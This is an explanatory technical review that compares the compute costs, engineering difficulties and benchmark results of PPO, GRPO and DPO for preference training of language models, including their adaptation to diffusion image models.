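Developers train large models on GPUs, processors with limited fast memory (80 GB on the GPUs used in many of these studies). An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at the usual 2 bytes per parameter. Training it takes about eight times as much memory, based on a common estimate of 16 bytes per trained parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss), and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages kept by Adam, the standard optimiser.

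Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *HybridFlow*, their paper on the training system of that name, that PPO's policy and value model both need this full amount, while the reward model and reference model need memory only for their weights. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 128 GB if it is being trained and 16 GB if it is frozen.

| Method | Training | Frozen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
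| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | 288 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 160 GB |
| DPO on fresh outputs, with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 160 GB |
| DPO on stored pairs | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| DPO on stored pairs, reference probabilities computed in advance | Policy | None | 128 GB |

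These totals assume that all the models are the same size and sit in GPU memory at once. They leave out activations, which are intermediate results stored during training, and the caches used to generate text. Even without these, PPO needs at least four 80 GB GPUs and DPO needs two. Sheng and colleagues store gradients at 4 bytes instead of 2, which would add 16 GB for each model being trained.

The saving in the last row is possible because the stored pairs and the reference model don't change. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from 01.AI, describes computing the reference log-probabilities before each round of training and looking them up as needed. PPO can't do this because the policy generates its outputs during training.

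GRPO can also run without its frozen models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty and therefore needs no reference model. For maths and code, an automatic check replaces the reward model, which reduces total memory to 128 GB. For open-ended conversation, however, the developers used a 32-billion-parameter model as a judge, and its weights alone need 64 GB.

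The memory comparison depends heavily on the assumption of equal sizes. Sheng and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter policy with a value model and a reward model of 70 billion parameters each. By the same arithmetic, PPO would need 1,494 GB for this setup, more than six times the 234 GB that DPO would need. The largest InstructGPT model, by contrast, had a reward model far smaller than its policy. If its value model was equally small, PPO needed only about 3% more memory than DPO would have.

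Developers can also move data out of GPU memory. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) give settings for running PPO with 70-billion-parameter models on 16 GPUs. The full memory budget would be 2,520 GB, about twice what 16 GPUs with 80 GB each can hold, so their software keeps Adam's data and the frozen models in the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower to access.

### Why generation takes most of the time

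When a network trains on a finished text of 1,000 tokens, it processes all the tokens in parallel. Generating the same text takes 1,000 sequential passes, because each token depends on the ones before it. In every pass the GPU has to read all the weights from memory, which is 16 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model. At 2 terabytes per second, each read takes about 8 milliseconds, so the whole text takes about 8 seconds. The GPU's arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

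Generating many texts at once is more efficient because they share each read of the model's weights. But each unfinished text needs its own cache of intermediate results in memory, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the text at every token. Hu and colleagues found that larger batches greatly increased generation speed, but that keeping all four PPO models on the same GPUs left too little memory for such batches. PPO's memory requirements can therefore also slow it down.

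In the first measurements on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, generation took 80% of PPO's training time. The researchers then spread the models over separate GPUs and used vLLM, a program designed for fast generation. With this set-up, they timed each stage of PPO on 1,024 prompts.

| Stage | 7 billion parameters, 16 GPUs | 70 billion parameters, 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Generating outputs | 263 s (56%) | 2,253 s (50%) |
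| Copying new weights to the generating program | 4 s (1%) | 112 s (2%) |
| Computing scores and probabilities | 33 s (7%) | 323 s (7%) |
| Training the policy and value model | 171 s (36%) | 1,801 s (40%) |
| Total | 471 s | 4,489 s |

This comes to about 2 GPU-hours per 1,024 prompts for the smaller model and 40 for the larger one. DPO on stored pairs would skip the first two stages. The training stage would involve one model instead of two, although DPO has to process two outputs for each prompt.

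PPO's speed also depends heavily on the software, so measurements from one system don't reliably predict its speed on another. DeepSpeed-Chat, an older system that Hu and colleagues tuned for the comparison, took 855 seconds for the smaller model and 10,407 for the larger. Sheng and colleagues found that HybridFlow processed between 1.5 and 20.6 times as many tokens per second as three other systems. The slowest of these had no generation cache and spent up to 81% of its time generating.

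Generation remains a bottleneck despite faster software. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68% of RLHF's running time, and *TAILROLL* (2026) reports that it takes 50% to 76% of a reinforcement learning step, depending on the task.

### Waiting for the longest output

Sheng and colleagues made every output exactly 1,024 tokens long to make the comparison between systems fair. Real outputs vary in length, and *TAILROLL* describes a small fraction that run orders of magnitude longer than the median. If training can't begin until the whole batch is complete, most GPUs finish early and wait.

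The Olmo 3 developers trained a reasoning model whose outputs averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000. They calculated that if each GPU had processed a fixed batch until the longest output was complete, up to 54% of the generating capacity would have been wasted. They avoided this by starting a new output whenever one finished. Even so, a typical step took 1,000 seconds, of which training took only 125. They used 20 machines for generation and 8 for training, and the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting.

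*DORA* (2026) explains that adding GPUs doesn't speed up a single long output, because its speed depends on how fast the GPU can read its memory. Discarding long outputs isn't a good alternative, because they contain valuable information for training.

Many developers now run generation and training at the same time. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed having the policy generate new outputs while training continues on older ones. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), generation and training run on separate GPUs, and generation stops only to receive new weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its developers use asynchronous training for nearly all their reinforcement learning tasks. The Olmo 3 team replaced the weights while outputs were still in progress, so the beginning and end of a text could come from different versions of the policy. This made training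 up to four times faster on the same hardware without reducing accuracy. With this and other improvements, a run that had taken about 15 days took 6.

The drawback is that the policy learns from outputs generated by an older version of itself. Developers correct for this with importance weights, which multiply each output's effect by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. An output that is now ten times as likely counts ten times as much. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Stable Asynchrony* that when the delay is long, a few outputs with very large weights can dominate an update and make training unstable. When this happens, they reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

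### When two programs disagree about the same model

Generating outputs on one set of GPUs and training on another means copying the policy's weights after each update. For a 70-billion-parameter policy, this is 140 GB. Sheng and colleagues report that the transfer takes up to 36% of an iteration. In Hu and colleagues' timings for OpenRLHF, which also separates the two stages, it takes only about 2%. The share depends on the network and on how long the other stages take, so neither figure applies generally.

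A subtler problem is that the generating program and the training program can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with the same up-to-date weights. Each program uses calculations optimised for its own task. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the causes, along with differences in numerical precision. When the probabilities differ, the outputs come from a slightly different policy from the one being trained.

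The generating and training programs usually give a token almost the same probability. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports an average difference of about 0.001 for ordinary tokens, but also describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and as low as 0.01 in the training program. Even one such token could cause training to collapse.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect by using a generating program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with and without this program. The average training reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with ordinary generation software, but rose to 0.753 with the matching program. Nothing else differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that rounding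 differences alone can ruin a training run.

Exact agreement makes generation slower. The Olmo 3 team used a remedy that takes less compute. They multiplied each token's loss by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities and capped that ratio so that no single token could dominate. DPO on stored pairs avoids the problem because one program can compute every probability in its loss.

### Getting PPO to work

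PPO can damage a model even if the hardware and software work correctly. Xu and colleagues trained CodeLlama-34B, Meta's code-writing model, on APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases. The reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, so errors in a reward model could not affect training. They added three changes to a baseline version of PPO, one after another. They also tried these changes on a preference task, training Llama 2 7B on people's choices between assistant responses and scoring the results with a separate reward model.

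| | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems | Assistant dialogue (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| And larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| And a moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

The percentages are the share of problems the model solved in at least one of five attempts. On the introductory problems, baseline PPO cut the model's original score by more than half, and the first change only restored it. A team that stopped at either point would have concluded that PPO was useless for this task.

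Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to the same average and spread, so that the size of an update doesn't depend on whether a success earns a reward of 1 or 10. Larger batches make each update less noisy by averaging over more outputs; the baseline batch size was only 64. The last change lets the reference model slowly follow the policy, whereas in standard RLHF it stays frozen. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves, but no longer keeps it close to its starting point. Because Xu and colleagues added the changes cumulatively, the results don't show how much each would achieve alone.

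On the preference task, baseline PPO achieved about 94% of the total improvement, so the three changes made little difference. This result comes from only one dataset and one model, but it suggests that PPO is easier to use for conversation or summaries than the code results imply.

PPO still has many settings. Hu and colleagues list eleven techniques they use to stabilise it, such as starting the value model from the reward model's weights and freezing the policy while the value model trains. In their run, the value model's learning rate was 18 times the policy's.

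### What DPO needs instead

DPO has fewer settings than RLHF, but its results depend on them. Developers have to tune the two main ones, the learning rate and β, together. A smaller β requires a larger shift in the log-probabilities for the same margin, so each pair keeps pushing the policy for longer, and a high learning rate can move it far from the reference model. The Olmo 3 team tried several learning rates, and also several dataset sizes because they found that DPO worked best if they stopped it early. Each trial takes fairly little compute, since the policy doesn't generate anything during training.

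Preparing preference pairs for DPO can take more work than the training. Xu and colleagues applied DPO to a Llama 2 model using SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. The model had learned instruction-following from a different dataset, so its outputs were unlike those in the pairs. After DPO, only 55.4% of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning it first on safe responses from SafeRLHF raised this to 71.8%, and removing the pairs in which both outputs were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Also removing the pairs in which both outputs were safe raised it to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86, because those pairs had taught the model which of two safe answers was more helpful.

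Stored pairs also go out of date as the policy changes. Replacing them with fresh outputs usually improves the result, but it means generating responses during training again. For its online stage, the Yi-Lightning team generated 16 responses to each prompt and used a reward model to form one preference pair from them, so at least 14 of the 16 did not enter the loss, whereas GRPO would have used them all.

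Generating fresh pairs can take even more compute when images are involved. *OViP* (2025) describes preference training for a model that answers questions about pictures, using altered pictures generated by a second model as negative examples. Training took about 17 hours on seven GPUs, three of which only ran supporting models. Apart from the weight updates and related processing, the slowest stage was generating 16 responses at a time, and the second slowest was generating the pictures.

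Developers can reduce the overhead by updating the generating copy of the policy less often. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that this lets many GPUs generate outputs in parallel without waiting for new weights. In most of their experiments, they used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation. The Olmo 3 team's 32-billion-parameter run instead used two and a half times as many machines for generation as for training. Olmo's long reasoning probably explains much of the difference, since Lanchantin and colleagues did not ask their model for a separate reasoning stage.

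Another approach is to generate fewer pairs. Earlier selection methods generated responses to every prompt and then chose the most useful pairs, which saved training time but not generation time. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) introduces DOTA, which selects the prompts first. It estimates how much a pair would change the current policy and generates responses only for the most promising prompts. A pair that the policy already orders correctly should change it little. On three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, DOTA cut total computation by a factor of three with no loss of performance across 13 tasks.

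Random selection might achieve some of this saving. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares an active selection method with random choice in online DPO and finds that random choice is hard to beat. A developer considering DOTA should therefore also test a random subset of the same size.

### Scaling up: hardware, labels and staff

In two projects that used both methods, reinforcement learning took far more GPU time than DPO. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two Qwen3 models to Cantonese. DPO took 14 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and 115 for the 30-billion-parameter model, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards took 441 and 1,256. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the developers ran DPO with several learning rates, and each run took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs, or at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. They later extended their best reinforcement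 learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, the extension cost about $226,000, compared with at most about $2,300 for each DPO run.

These comparisons are not like for like, because DPO and reinforcement learning had different purposes and used different data in both projects. The Olmo figure for DPO also excludes the cost of producing its 200,000 preference pairs, for which two other models wrote long reasoning texts. Developers can reuse such pairs in every run, but they still have to pay to generate them once.

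The largest reinforcement learning runs are now far bigger. In his December 2026 lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert compares the GPU-hours used for reinforcement learning with those used for pretraining, the initial training on general text. For DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, reinforcement learning used about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, released in October 2026, it used over 1.7 times as many, and for Inkling 2 Small, released a month later, about four times as many, although this last figure relies on an estimate of the number of GPUs. Lambert cautions that GPU-hours don't measure how busy the GPUs are. Because reinforcement learning spends so much time generating text, its share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of GPU-hours.

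Most of this computing goes into tasks with automatic checks and into agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions with tools, so it is a poor guide to the computing needed to train on people's preferences. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Lambert shows how long a single attempt at a task took on one day of a training run at Microsoft AI. The median was 93 minutes for software engineering, with 249 turns, and 51 minutes for web research. For instruction following, the category closest to preference training, it was 2 minutes, with a single turn. A summary would take even less time, since the 8-billion-parameter model, at 8 milliseconds per token, would write thirty tokens in about a quarter of a second.

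A trained reward model can score any number of new outputs, so PPO can use prompts for which no one has compared two answers. Hu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 200,000 preference pairs, then ran PPO on 80,000 prompts with no further labels. If a person took one minute to compare two outputs, judging a new pair for each of those prompts would take over 1,300 hours, and the pairs would start to go out of date as soon as the policy changed.

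DPO can also need fewer human labels if a reward model ranks its fresh outputs, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, because the reduction comes from the reward model, whichever loss is used to train the policy. But the reward model only extends judgements people have already made. If developers change their minds about what counts as a better summary, they need new comparisons under either method, and RLHF also needs a new reward model.

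Staff skill is harder to measure, although the systems papers give some idea of the work involved. The Olmo 3 team first tried starting new outputs as old ones finished, but this was slower than the method it replaced until they added a process to keep the queue full. The DeepSeek developers tried sending out a new prompt whenever a group of GRPO outputs was complete, but found that one long output could hold up the whole group. Failures can also be hard to notice. In one GRPO run in the study of mismatched programs, the usual measures of policy drift looked normal for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

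Open-source systems now solve many of these problems. OpenRLHF provides ready-made scripts, and HybridFlow lets developers write the main PPO loop in a few lines. PPO is therefore much easier to start than it was in 2023, but someone still has to recognise when a run is going wrong. With DPO on stored pairs, the hardest work is choosing and cleaning the data, which requires knowledge of the task more than of distributed computing.

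## Head-to-head experiments on text and images

RLHF usually costs more to run than DPO, so developers need to know whether it produces better outputs. Early experiments gave conflicting results. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO was better than PPO at writing positive film reviews and at least as good at summarising Reddit posts. A year later, Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead on assistant dialogue and far ahead on programming problems. Both comparisons changed more than the algorithm. In later experiments that held more conditions fixed, the choice between PPO and DPO mattered less than the choice of dataset, and less than whether the policy trained on stored or fresh outputs.

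### PPO's early lead on dialogue and code

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic comparisons that Rafailov and colleagues had used, and asked GPT-4 to compare responses from the PPO and DPO models. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. The researchers also tried an iterated version of DPO, in which the policy writes new responses and a separate reward model labels them. This narrowed PPO's lead to 36% against 28%, with 36% ties.

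Iteration helped more on SafeRLHF, the dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. The share of DPO's answers that were safe rose from 86.7% after one round of new responses to 99.7% after two, slightly above PPO's 99.5%. But DPO's answers were much less helpful than PPO's. On a helpfulness scale where zero is the level of a publicly released model, iterated DPO scored −2.96 after four rounds and PPO scored 1.69.

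The gap was widest on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, ran them on the public test cases, and submitted ten for hidden tests.

| CodeLlama-34B after | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.2% |
| DPO on stored programs | 0.0% |
| Iterated DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote meaningless snippets of code. The PPO model scored 22.4%, a record at the time, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, a larger specialised model.

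These figures provide little evidence about learning from human preferences, because the experiment used none. PPO trained on programs the policy generated during training, with test results as a nearly perfect measure of correctness for the reward. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from an existing dataset, which the policy had not written.

Iterated DPO also used the checker and still did worse than the model without preference training, so stale data can't be the whole explanation. On APPS, the other programming dataset, the researchers sampled five programs per problem from the starting model and used the tests to sort them into pairs. If none of the five was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen output. Training on these pairs lowered the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. But PPO's gain depended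 on the size of the model. With the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, PPO scored slightly below the starting model at all three levels of difficulty.

Xu and colleagues had also put considerable work into improving PPO, and DPO's results depend on tuning as well. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured this dependence in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with many combinations of learning rate, training length and β, using DPO and two variants. LN-DPO divides each implicit reward by the length of the output, while SimPO also normalises for length but drops the reference model. The search took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

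The three methods performed almost equally at their best settings. A separate reward model preferred DPO's response to SimPO's 47.5% of the time. When Ahrabian and colleagues instead compared runs at the 75th percentile of each method, DPO's share fell to 44.3%, and many DPO runs had barely improved on the fine-tuned model they started from. These results show that comparing a carefully tuned method with one at its default settings partly measures the difference in tuning. They don't show whether PPO is harder to tune than DPO, because the study did not include PPO.

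### The dataset against the algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, applied both methods to Tülu 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used the same prompts for both and fitted PPO's reward model to the same preference pairs that DPO trained on. They tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks, grouped into factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, and averaged the six group scores. The starting model averaged 56.8.

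| Dataset | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteers' votes | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | Votes on forum answers | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Human labellers | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Synthetic | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. But the choice of dataset mattered far more, with a gap of 6.3 points between the best and worst datasets under each method. Both methods also ranked the datasets in the same order, so a developer could have used DPO to find the best of them for PPO.

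Ivison and colleagues ran DPO alone on a wider selection of 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback. The averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and the low end was mostly due to lower safety scores. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because volunteers on that site tend to prefer more toxic answers. Without that drop, the average would have been 57.2, slightly above the starting model's. Excluding the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the averages range from 56.2 to 61.0, and this 4.8-point spread is still about seven times PPO's average lead.

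It isn't clear which property of the data is responsible, because the datasets differ in their prompts, who wrote the responses and who judged them. Size seems to matter little. Training on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave a score of 58.0, and training on HH-RLHF's 158,530 pairs gave 58.1. The two versions of UltraFeedback contain the same responses and differ only in whether the preference comes from one overall score or from an average of scores for separate aspects. The version with averaged scores did better by 0.7 points, as much as PPO gained over DPO on average.

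PPO's lead also varied widely between skills. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Single datasets account for much of this variation. The safety gain comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO lost less of the model's original caution and scored 12.1 points higher than DPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other in safety. On Nectar, PPO led by 6.6 points in coding and 5.4 in reasoning but trailed by 8.0 in truthfulness. The researchers found that PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain some of the gain on those problems. In instruction following, the group closest to ordinary assistant use, the average difference was 0.1 points.

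The researchers also varied two other components of PPO that a developer can improve, the reward model and the prompts. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mixture of data raised its score on a standard test of reward models from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained against it averaged 61.6, slightly below the original 62.2.

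Prompts helped when they closely matched the test. Using prompts from GSM8K's training set with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy to 62%, from 46% for the starting model. A general mixture with extra maths and code prompts didn't help Tülu 2, and it lowered the score substantially when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B. PPO with the mixed prompts scored 58.9, compared with 65.8 for PPO with the large reward model and 64.1 for DPO.

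This design controls for the human or synthetic labels, but PPO still had a separate reward model and fresh outputs, and used more computation.

Some later summaries have misreported these results. Raheja and Pochhi's survey says Ivison and colleagues showed that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is of high quality. The published scores contradict this, because PPO's lead on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, was as large as on any other. The survey also has a table that gives Llama 3 8B a score of 28.4% with PPO and 25.1% with DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. The table is not usable as evidence for either method, because it credits these scores to the 2022 InstructGPT paper and the 2023 DPO paper, and Meta did not release Llama 3 until 2024.

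### Stored outputs against fresh ones

Meta's 2025 study isolates one of PPO's two advantages, training on fresh outputs. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same scorer for every version of training, including offline DPO, whose pairs came from its own starting model. The versions of DPO were intended to differ only in how recent a copy of the policy wrote the outputs. Because every version used a scorer, the study can't show what happens when a developer has no reward model.

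The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For open-ended requests, they trained it on 1,000 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT, for up to 1,500 steps, or nearly fifty passes. They then tested it on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a model judge compares the policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length, because judges tend to favour longer answers. Each benchmark had two judges, GPT-4o and an older version of GPT-4.

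| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

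(The published table has the headings of its two middle columns the wrong way round. The arrangement here agrees with the paper's other results.)

Online DPO beat offline DPO in all four columns, by 12 to 30 points. It also beat GRPO in three columns, by 4 to 8 points, but GRPO led by 4 on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. With only one benchmark and one judge, either online DPO or GRPO could have appeared better.

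Refreshing the outputs every 10 steps gave nearly all of the benefit on AlpacaEval but only 5 of the 12 points on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. With a refresh every 100 steps, training on open-ended requests became too unstable.

The maths results follow the same pattern with smaller gaps. The figures below are average accuracy over 50 attempts at each problem.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath |
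|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 33.9% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% |

The scores in the last four rows are practically the same, given standard errors of about one point on MATH500. GRPO scored 55.7% with 4 outputs per prompt and the 58.1% in the table with 8, but did no better with 12.

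This is hard to reconcile with the failure of iterated DPO on Xu and colleagues' programming problems, where an automatic check was also available. The two studies used different tasks and models, and they built their pairs differently. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any problem for which the policy produced no correct answer, whereas Xu and colleagues inserted a solution from the dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues also refreshed the outputs during training. Any of these differences could matter, and neither study separated their effects.

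Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether using only two of the generated outputs was hurting DPO's performance. They paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and averaged the losses, which made no substantial difference. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, a common remedy for likelihood displacement, didn't help either. In their runs, the chosen answers had not become much less likely in the first place.

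Training on fresh outputs also caused problems with answer length. In the maths runs, online DPO could collapse into very short answers if the reference model stayed frozen. Early in training, the policy's shorter answers were more often correct, so the preference pairs rewarded brevity, and an unstable run made the answers extremely short. Updating the reference model together with the copy that generated the answers prevented the collapse. On open-ended requests, answers grew longer because the reward model scored longer answers higher. The researchers therefore chose the saved version of the policy with the highest reward after adjusting for length.

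The DPO and GRPO runs in this study also differed in their training settings. On open-ended requests, the weight on staying near the reference model was 0.01 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO. On maths, it was 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO, and the reference model moved during the online DPO runs but not during the GRPO runs. These differences could easily explain a gap of a few points between online DPO and GRPO. They are much less likely to explain the gap between offline and online DPO on open-ended requests, where those settings were the same. All the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and every judge of open-ended quality was a model.

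The choice of which tasks to reward also had a large effect. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone cut MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of task together raised accuracy to 57.3%, and the resulting model scored 65.6 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge, slightly more than the model trained on open-ended requests alone.

### Why fresh outputs might help

A reward model's labels on fresh outputs contain no new information about what people prefer, so their benefit needs explaining. Tang and colleagues (2024) compared offline and online training with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss. According to Swamy and colleagues, Tang's group ruled out several other explanations and concluded that feedback is more useful on outputs that the policy is likely to produce. Swamy and colleagues found this insufficient because it doesn't explain how such feedback helps.

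The researchers returned to summarising Reddit posts, this time with Pythia, a family of small open models. They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training so that no difference could come from PPO. Offline training used the human preference pairs. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model fitted to the same human pairs picked the best and the worst as the chosen and rejected outputs. Both versions used the same starting model, settings and number of training steps. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers reduced the number of human comparisons.

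They then tested possible explanations one at a time.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The online policy had more training | Give offline DPO a second pass through its data | Gap remained |
| GPT-4o has a bias towards online outputs | Score the policies on the training objective instead | Gap remained |
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | Use the same constraint in both | Gap remained |
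| Extra samples make the best policy easier to find | Nearly triple the number of prompts for online training | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only pairs written by the starting model | Online training still improved the offline policy |

The separate reward model also predicted unseen human choices better than DPO's implicit reward did, and was better at picking the best of several new summaries, even though both started from the same model and trained on the same data. This fits the explanation Swamy and colleagues favour, which is that recognising a good summary is easier to learn than writing one (a generation–verification gap).

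If that is right, the advantage of online training should disappear on tasks where judging is no easier than writing. They constructed two such tasks. In the first, summaries could be only two words long, which left little to plan. A round of online training improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point. In the second, the score was ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the output in the same order. To judge by that score, a model practically has to know the human summary, and could then just write it. Online training did not improve the score, although a second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, which shows that improvement was still possible.

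Both predictions held, which is stronger evidence than a fit to existing results would be. But the two tasks are each unusual in other ways, and GPT-4o supplied both the preferences for the two-word summaries and the final verdicts.

One test in the table suggests that the origin of the stored pairs also matters. The human comparisons in the main experiment involved summaries from many models. When the stored pairs all came from the starting model, a round of online training from that model only matched offline DPO. Online training helped only when it began from the policy that offline DPO had already trained, whose outputs now differed from the stored pairs. In Meta's study, the stored pairs also came from the starting model, and repeatedly replacing them as the policy changed improved the policy. These results suggest that preference pairs become less useful as the policy moves away from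 them. A developer with a fixed set of human comparisons could test this cheaply by fitting a reward model to them and running one extra round of DPO on the policy's latest outputs.

### Adapting the DPO loss to images

Most of the image generators in this research are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. They learn to do this by training on images to which developers have added noise. In the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024, updated 2026), Liu, Shao and colleagues explain why DPO can't be applied directly to these models. DPO's loss requires the probability of the finished output, but a diffusion model could reach the same picture through a vast number of different sequences of intermediate images, and adding up the probabilities of all of them is impossible in practice.

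Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, gets round this in three steps. It first replaces the probability of the picture with that of a whole route from noise to picture. Because this still requires an average over routes, it then moves that average outside the logistic function. This gives an upper bound on the loss, and the method can estimate that bound from one randomly chosen step. Finally, it adds noise to the picture from the dataset, because it can't easily sample the routes the policy would have taken to that picture.

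What remains is a comparison of errors. Let E be the policy's error in undoing one step of noise, measured as the divergence between its step and the correct one, and let E_ref be the reference model's error. With T steps in total,

loss = −log σ( −βT × [ (E(chosen) − E_ref(chosen)) − (E(rejected) − E_ref(rejected)) ] )

Suppose βT is 10 and, on the chosen picture, the policy's error is 0.50 and the reference model's is 0.52. On the rejected picture, they are 0.56 and 0.53. The bracket is −0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05, so the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.474, down from 0.693 at the start. The policy has become better at restoring the chosen picture and worse at restoring the rejected one.

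As with text, the loss depends only on how the policy's error changes on the chosen picture relative to the rejected one. If the policy's errors were 0.54 on the chosen picture and 0.61 on the rejected one, it would be worse than the reference model on both, yet the loss would be lower still, at 0.437. Diffusion-DPO can therefore reduce its loss without learning to make the chosen kind of picture more reliably. The two approximations also mean that the image version, unlike the text version, isn't an exact rewriting of RLHF's objective.

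The method needs relatively little compute because it generates no images during training. But it treats a preference between two finished images as if it applied equally to every step, although different steps influence different aspects of the image. Later variants weight the steps differently or collect separate preferences for them. Another variant, D3PO, has the policy produce the noisy intermediate images itself, which adds the compute of generating images during training.

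### Reinforcement learning on image models

Reinforcement learning needs a probability it can raise or lower, and a diffusion model supplies one at each step. Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), by Black and colleagues, treats removing noise as a series of decisions, much as PPO treats the tokens of a text. The policy generates a picture, a scorer assigns a reward, and the update uses it to adjust the log-probability of every step that led to the picture. One version clips the updates as PPO does, so that it can reuse pictures from a slightly older policy.

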